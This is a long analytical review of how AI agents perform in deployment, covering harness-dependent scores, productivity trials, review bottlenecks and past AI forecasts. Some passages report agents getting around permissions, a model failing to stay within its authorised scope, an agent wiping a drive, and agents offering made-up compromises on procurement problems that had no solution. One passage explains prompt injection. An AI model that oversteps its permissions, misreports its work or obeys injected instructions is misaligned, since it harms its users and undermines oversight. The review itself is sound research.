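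Pan and colleagues suspect that people may stay involved even after the agents' weaknesses are fixed. In many of their cases, the agent supports an expert, such as a nurse or an on-call engineer, who is responsible for the decision. A lower error rate would make the expert's work easier, but the expert would still be responsible.

### One model in four products

Published scores usually come from a different harness than the one customers use. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 94 tasks from seven companies, in fields such as procurement, finance, recruitment and clinical trials. It tested six models in commercial products, for a total of 14 combinations. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100.

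| Product | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 53.45 | 47.59 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. The gap was 24 points on finance tasks but only four on procurement. Claude did best in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, but OpenAI's model did better in GitHub Copilot than in OpenAI's own product, Codex. These results would have been hard to predict from the models' names alone.

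The 11-point gap is probably not noise. Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and report a 95% interval of 1.83 points either way, but that figure is only the standard deviation of the three runs. A proper 95% interval would be about 4.5 points either way, still much less than 11. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, and models sometimes score their own work too highly. That could have raised its results relative to GPT-5.2's, but it can't easily explain a gap between two products that run the same model.

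Lu and colleagues describe the score of 64.41 as evidence of a large gap between research and production. The tasks include difficulties that most benchmarks leave out. Companies had not written down all their requirements, and when a procurement problem had no solution, most agents presented a made-up compromise instead of saying so. But nobody ran the same tasks in a "research" version, so the difference between 64 here and about 80% on SWE-bench Verified does not measure how much performance drops in production. The score also includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks that a company would accept.

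The recruitment tasks show how hard it is to interpret such a score. In one of them, the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and the grader compares its choice with the interviews the company held. If the company also picked six, choosing at random would score 25 on average. The best combination averaged 38.91 across all the recruitment tasks. A second human recruiter might disagree with the first almost as often as the agent did, but Lu and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

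AlphaEval also shows agents with far more freedom than most of those in the survey. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46 turns and 14 minutes per task, on work that Lu and colleagues estimate would take a professional about 26 hours. However, the tests ran in a sealed environment, so wrong answers had no real-world consequences.

### What a better model does not fix

To deploy such an agent, a company has to connect it to its own systems. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that old systems and their security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do. A better model can help by working out an unfamiliar tool from its documentation, which Devin failed to do with some of Answer.AI's tools, but it still can't log in to a database until someone gives it an account.

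Upgrading to a new model can also break a team's instructions and software, which were adapted to the old model's behavior. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep an older model running alongside the new one for this reason. When Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, 63% had little confidence that a model update would improve their product. A benchmark gain may therefore take months to reach customers even after the company has access to the new model.

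Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Three others run the agent in a separate copy of the system and check its changes before they go live. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could sometimes get around those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings. Companies will probably relax such limits as models make fewer mistakes, but even a very good model needs some, because a rare mistake can do serious damage. Solozobov mentions a report from December 2025 that Google's programming tool Antigravity had wiped a user's entire drive.

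Attackers are a separate problem from mistakes. An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter text written to manipulate it, such as a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. Researchers call this prompt injection. Better models resist it more often, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so an average success rate is a poor measure of security. In the survey, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data, although about half served only the company's own employees, who are less likely than strangers to attack them.

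Cost and delay were relatively small obstacles. The interviewed teams considered the cost of running a model negligible next to the pay of the experts it assists. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only about 15% of respondents called delay a critical problem. For voice agents, however, a pause of a few seconds spoils the conversation, so a more capable but slower model can make the product worse.

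Today's prices may also be misleading. According to Exame, Cognition could spend up to $800 million more in 2026 than it takes in, partly because it spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year renting computers. When investors cover part of a product's costs, it spreads faster, but its price may rise later. However, Cognition reported in December 2026 that it had made Devin up to 40% more cost-efficient.

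Human checking has a cost that depends directly on how good the agent is. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand, the agent's work is acceptable with probability p, and checking takes r minutes. If the work fails the check, the person does the task by hand. The expected time is

r + (1 − p) × H

so the agent saves time only if r is less than p × H. One of the Answer.AI testers needed about 90 minutes to write a feature by hand. With a 15% chance of success, the agent would have saved time only if checking its work took less than 13.5 minutes. In fact the tester spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work. With a two-thirds chance of success, checking could take up to an hour. This explains how a product can go from useless to worthwhile without becoming fully reliable. A better model helps on both sides of the inequality if its work is also easier to check.

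Someone also has to take responsibility for the mistakes that aren't caught. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares that a chatbot on its website had given a customer. A better model would produce fewer such cases but would not change who pays. After an accident, a company may also have to show who authorised the agent to do what, and Solozobov argues that the records many systems keep aren't sufficient for this. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and record-keeping for "high-risk" uses, however accurate the model is. For many of these uses, the duties are now due to start in December 2027.

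### Why some products take months and others years

The time from a first public showing to a general release has varied enormously:

| System | First public showing | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months |
| Devin | March 2024 | December 2024 | 9 months |
| Apple's more personal Siri | June 2024 | Not yet in January 2026 | Over 19 months |
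| Driverless cars | November 2007 | October 2020 | Almost 13 years |

In June 2024, Apple presented a version of its voice assistant Siri that would draw on the user's messages and emails and carry out actions inside apps. Apple postponed these features in March 2025. Craig Federighi, its head of software, later explained that the first version had not reached the quality customers expected. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help run the new Siri, which was still due later that year.

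In November 2007, six driverless cars completed a course of about 60 miles through traffic in a mock town, in a race that the US military research agency DARPA held. Nearly 13 years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo grew out of a Google project that started in 2009.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a "research preview" in February 2025 and made it generally available three months later. Programming agents already existed, so the three-month figure somewhat understates the time from prototype to product. Counting from Devin's benchmark result of March 2024, the preview came after about eleven months and the general release after fourteen, which is still very fast compared with the cars.

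A programmer can reject a bad patch and go back to the previous version, but nobody can undo a car crash. A self-driving car therefore has to be more reliable than a coding tool before it is useful. A car that handles 99% of trips safely would still need a driver, because it would fail a commuter about seven times a year.

Deployment also depended on access. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer and uses the files and tools already there, much like the simple harnesses in coding benchmarks, so the research system and the product were nearly the same. Many programmers could start using Claude Code right away. Apple's features needed access to personal data and to many other companies' apps, and most Siri users would have had no convenient way to check an action before it took effect. Waymo also needed permits, detailed maps and a fleet of vehicles.

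These four cases suggest explanations but differ in too many ways to test them. Devin also shows that a product can be released quickly without being useful. But if the explanations are right, they help with particular forecasts. For example, an agent that drafts replies for customer support staff should reach users well before one that issues refunds on its own, even if both run on the same model and get the same score.

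### Products that companies hold back

Companies sometimes withhold some of a working system's abilities from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety rules, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers.

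A published cybersecurity score for GPT-6 Astra could therefore measure the model accurately and still be wrong for nearly every customer. Restrictions can also affect legitimate work, as happened when safety filters lowered some scores on GDPx. Greater capability either helps with the other obstacles or makes little difference to them, but it makes this one worse because it is the reason for the restriction.

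OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October 2026. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Permissions are meant to contain this kind of failure, but OpenAI evidently did not consider them sufficient in this case.

Restrictions on a model's abilities can be temporary. OpenAI has said that it plans to widen access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity functions and loosen some of the safeguards. Competitors may also release a similar model with fewer restrictions, which would shorten the delay for customers willing to switch. A forecast about a dangerous ability therefore needs separate dates for when it will appear in the laboratory, when approved customers will get it and when everyone else will.

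## Measured effects once agents are in use

An agent can do acceptable work for its users and still change their total output much less than people would expect from its test scores. Researchers have to measure the change by comparing what people produce with and without AI. Most careful comparisons are of programmers, who adopted agents early and whose work leaves detailed records.

### The slowdown of early 2025

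*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from these projects, each taking about two hours. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

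Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

The participants in METR's trial knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, which left less room for AI to help. Other researchers found large gains on simpler work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which developers using GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. Those developers guessed that they had gained about 35%, so people can underestimate the gains from AI as well as overestimate them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues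 combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an early code-completion tool raised the number of finished tasks by 26%.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more developers and a wider range of projects. METR (2026) published the results in February, based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
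|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI saved time. METR also considers the data unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

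This selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. Across all ten, AI saves 18.5% of the time. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

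The size of the bias is unknown, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed METR's data and found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the overall estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the missing cases could still be more favourable than anything in the data.

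It is less clear which way some problems bias the results. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with AI than without it.

The selection could also hide a trend. As tools improve, developers will probably keep more of the tasks that AI helps with most out of trials, so a series of such trials could show a constant effect even if the real effect grew every year.

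### Speed and value

METR's later results come from surveys and company data. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI was helping them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

These answers can both be right, because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. METR distinguishes two measures:

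uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

Here, "old tasks" are what a person did before AI, and "new tasks" are what the same person does now. For example, suppose a developer used to fix ten bugs in a 40-hour week. AI cuts the time to fix a bug from four hours to three, and the time to build a data dashboard from ten hours to one. The developer now fixes ten bugs in 30 hours and builds ten dashboards in the remaining ten. The uplift on old tasks is 40/30, or 1.3, because the bugs alone used to take 40 hours and now take 30. The new tasks would have taken 140 hours without AI and now take 40, so the uplift on them is 3.5.

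The developer can truthfully say that this week's work would have taken 3.5 times as long without AI. But without AI the developer wouldn't have built the dashboards at all, so they were probably not worth ten hours each. For this reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time coding agents save as an upper bound.

The survey answers may also be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

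### A job with one fast step

Even a real tenfold speedup on one step of a job may change the total very little. Imagine a software team that spends ten hours of work on each new feature:

| Step | Before | Writing ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to build | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Writing the code | 4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Reviewing and correcting it | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Testing and releasing it | 2 hours | 2 hours |
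| Total | 10 hours | 6.4 hours |

The team can now make 10/6.4, or about 1.6, times as many features with the same number of hours. The general formula is

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the time that the faster step used to take, and k is how many times faster it has become. If writing the code took no time at all, the speedup would still be less than 1.7. If reviewing the agent's code took 4.5 hours instead of three, it would fall to about 1.3.

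A team gets the full benefit of faster coding only if people change roles. Suppose a team has ten people who each work 40 hours a week: four write code, three review it, and three do everything else. Each feature takes ten hours of work in total, so they finish 40 a week. When writing becomes ten times faster, the four writers could produce code for 400 features, but the three reviewers can still review only 40, so output doesn't rise. If most of the writers become reviewers and testers, the team can finish about 62 features a week.

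A later improvement can then have a larger effect. Before the team had agents, cutting review from three hours to one would have raised its output by 25%. Once writing takes 0.4 hours, the same cut raises output by 45%, because review is a larger share of the work. A forecaster who extrapolates from the small gains of the first improvement could therefore underestimate the next one.

METR (2026) makes a similar calculation for tasks that people give to Claude. If AI cuts the time these tasks take by 80%, and the tasks have a weight of 0.11 in total output, output rises by about 17%. METR thinks this is probably still too high, partly because the 80% comes from the specific requests that people chose to give Claude.

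The same reasoning may explain a large gap in METR's findings at Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's capability index was rising only about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. But the answers need not be wildly wrong, since by the formula a 12-fold speedup on 55% of the work would double the speed of the whole.

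### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of bottleneck at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

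The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things at the company also changed, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI as they would have without it. Two other methods, which compare each user only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% that could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

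Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first started using AI, but in a month-by-month analysis it had roughly doubled after nine months of use. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of this increase. The researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of the better models developers were getting over the same period, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

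The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests at the company, which more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewers checked rose from 19% to 84%.

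This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and AI-written changes did not seem to need unusually many fixes in the following two weeks. However, these figures can miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain, and any such problems may only appear later.

The company was an unusually favourable place for AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, and the monthly cost of Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects, found no speedup. The newer projects also used more modern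 programming languages, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

### From code to released software

A pull request is still only a step towards something people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own:

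| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Comparing these figures slightly exaggerates how much of the increase in coding fails to reach releases. The 180% includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because such agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is fairer to compare with the 30%.

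Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ describes how strongly the step depends on the earlier output, and σ describes how easily more of that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that replacing human effort this way is very hard. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, twice as much code raises the next step's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Unlimited code would hardly raise it further.

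The estimate of σ reflects how people worked between 2022 and 2026. If agents could also review and release software, they would relieve the bottleneck, and the estimate would no longer apply.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps increased from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could be where agents help most.

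### Ability and adoption

Effects on the whole economy also depend on how many firms use AI. According to the US Census Bureau, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026 (discussed in Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026, and Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). If agents' time horizons double every four months, they quadrupled over the same eight months.

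The Census series measures adoption, not ability. Suppose that AI raises output by 10% at every firm that uses it, and that all firms are the same size. If adoption rose from 18% to 22%, the average gain across all firms would rise from 1.8% to 2.2%. If the tools became twice as useful while adoption stayed at 18%, the average gain would rise from 1.8% to 3.6%. Someone who knew only the average could not tell whether the tools or adoption had changed.

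The series also counts a firm as a user whether AI does a little of its work or a lot. Lobentanzer reviews a 238-doctor trial of two products that draft notes from recorded consultations. Doctors used them in only about a third of visits. One product, Nabla, reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% across all visits. If all of that saving came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved about 30% in those visits. Doctors may have picked the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit would probably save less than 30%. The other product, DAX, had no clear effect although doctors used it about as often, so low use can't explain every disappointing result.

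### Two readings of the slow effects

One reading is that test scores overstate how useful agents are. METR's first trial supports it, as do the small gains in older code projects, the many new apps that hardly anyone uses, and METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests. On this reading, review is slow because much of the agents' work needs correcting, and output will not rise much until the agents improve.

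The other reading is that agents are already useful but firms have not yet reorganised around them. He and colleagues point out that the computers companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows and trained their staff. This reading fits the growth in output over nine months of use and many developers' refusal to work without AI. The refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers in the first trial liked tools that were slowing them down. Rising sales of agents have the same weakness, since they reflect what customers expect or enjoy rather than what customers produce with the agents.

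Shortcomings in the agents' work and the way firms are organised probably both limit output to some extent, but the forecast depends on which matters more. If it is mainly the agents' work, a pause in AI progress would also stop most of the growth in output. If it is mainly the way firms are organised, output could keep growing for years with today's models.

A company could help separate the effect of newer models from that of experience and new ways of working by keeping a randomly chosen group of developers on the same model for a year. If their output kept rising as fast as that of colleagues with newer models, experience and new ways of working would be the main cause.

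A company could also move people from writing code to reviewing it in some teams but not in others. In the ten-person example, output should rise from 40 features a week towards 62 if the only problem is a lack of reviewers. If the new reviewers spend their time sending bad code back, output will stay much closer to 40.

Firms founded around agents offer another comparison, because they have no old workflows to change. If agents are as useful as their scores suggest, these firms should release far more working software per employee than older competitors with similar products. Researchers would have to include the new firms that failed and count only software that customers use.

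## How earlier forecasts turned out

Since 2022, several groups have recorded people's predictions about AI and later compared them with the results. Most of the questions were about benchmark scores. Forecasters generally did worse on the few questions about revenue, public opinion or what agents would do at work.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

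| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups clearly expected too little progress, although no single row proves a mistake, since an event with a probability of 10% still happens one time in ten. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because a better model tends to do better on all four. But however closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four could not be higher than the lowest number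 in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is some support for extrapolating trends, though not specifically for AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. But a forecaster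 who predicted no change in AI scores would have done very badly.

### The survey for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest later surveyed 421 people about AI agents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The participants were not typical of the public. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

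Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later. Four of the benchmarks test agents on software, computer security, desktop tasks and machine learning research. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
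| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

The later starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from OpenAI's model o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 40 points, or 30 starting from the o3 scores. The median forecasts were about 6.5 points too low on average, but the square of that bias, 43, is less than a third of the mean squared error, 152. The rest came from variation in the forecasts' errors, which adding the same number of points to all four forecasts could not have removed.

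### Why the forecasters missed

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some didn't extend the trend because they thought the tasks were too hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well at hacking tasks attracts scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

Respondents also had an outdated starting point for Cybench. AI Digest told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted were also too low, at 66% for the best harness. Cybench has only 40 tasks, but chance can't easily explain such large errors, because the standard error at a score of 82% is about 6 points.

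The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies worked hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI's reviewer found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. He doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than he had assumed, which makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation.

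Some respondents may also have started from too high a score. According to AI Digest, o3's 71.7% was for the best of five attempts, while the survey question allowed only one. The best valid score in December 2024 was 62%.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the result, but only because two errors cancelled out. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also guessed too high. In May 2025, he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

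The respondents judged their own uncertainty about benchmarks well. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 of them gave a usable 80% interval, a range that should contain the result four times in five. On average, 81% of the intervals did, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests, because they all answered the same five questions, and a single unexpected result could have made most of the intervals for that benchmark wrong.

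Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. An accurate one-year forecast of scores was therefore not much evidence about whether human-level machines would arrive by 2030.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might develop until it surpassed people at nearly everything. The scenario included many numbers, so the AI Futures Project, which created it, could later estimate how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario.

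AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace at about 65%. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed twelve months ahead would take about 18 months. The predictions did not all fail in the same way:

| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
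| Valuation of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 85% forecast was for only a few months ahead. Reaching it required a 13-point gain from 72%, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

The overall figure of 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the graders first averaged within each category. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

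The time horizon graph that the AI Futures Project originally shared contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph but at 1.04 times the pace of the underlying model, so readers who relied on the graph would have expected faster growth than occurred. It seems fairest to grade a forecast on what its readers were given, although the corrected figure is more useful for judging the model.

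In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and one of its forecasters used 75%. Part of the increase could come from a change in method, because the graders had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench Verified. They considered the scenario's early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 section predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, but they found no sign of that.

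Forecasters can still be right about the timing if the pace is below 100%. In a note from November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were later. The median can be later than the most likely year because human-level AI could be delayed for a long time but could not arrive before the forecast was made. If the most likely path is faster than the median, actual progress should be slower than that path more than half the time.

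The same forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. They shortened their forecasts again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but says many of these changes should have come months earlier. If he is right, even forecasters who follow AI full-time wait too long for an authoritative report to confirm what they could already have worked out.

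### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's predictions of METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

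On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already met the public's forecast for December and was only about 20 minutes short of the other two. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had published in March 2025. The panel forecast roughly that older trend, although recent models had been improving faster.

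The panel also had old data. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but the model was not yet on METR's chart. Anyone who treated 1.5 hours as the state of the art was using an outdated figure.

METR's November update probably put the result further above the panel's forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was reportedly about a work week (40 hours). For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon. If that ratio held for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon would be about 3.7 hours. METR's correction to its curves reduced the ratio for recent models, so GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is more likely to be above 3.7 hours than below.

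The experts' forecast for an 80% horizon of eight hours was slower still, with a median date of 2030. Together with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to well over two years. The two medians may come from different people, and a slowdown could still happen. But at a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes would reach eight hours in less than ten months.

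In an earlier round, the same panel's forecast for a coding benchmark was probably too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%, so it is unclear how far off the forecast was.

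Individual forecasters had similar surprises. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. Forecasters should sometimes be surprised by a strong model, but being surprised twice in the same direction suggests that they didn't adjust enough the first time.

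### Ten tasks, graded early

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, made some of the most detailed forecasts for 2026. In January, she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The reported time horizon of a work week is right at that higher figure.

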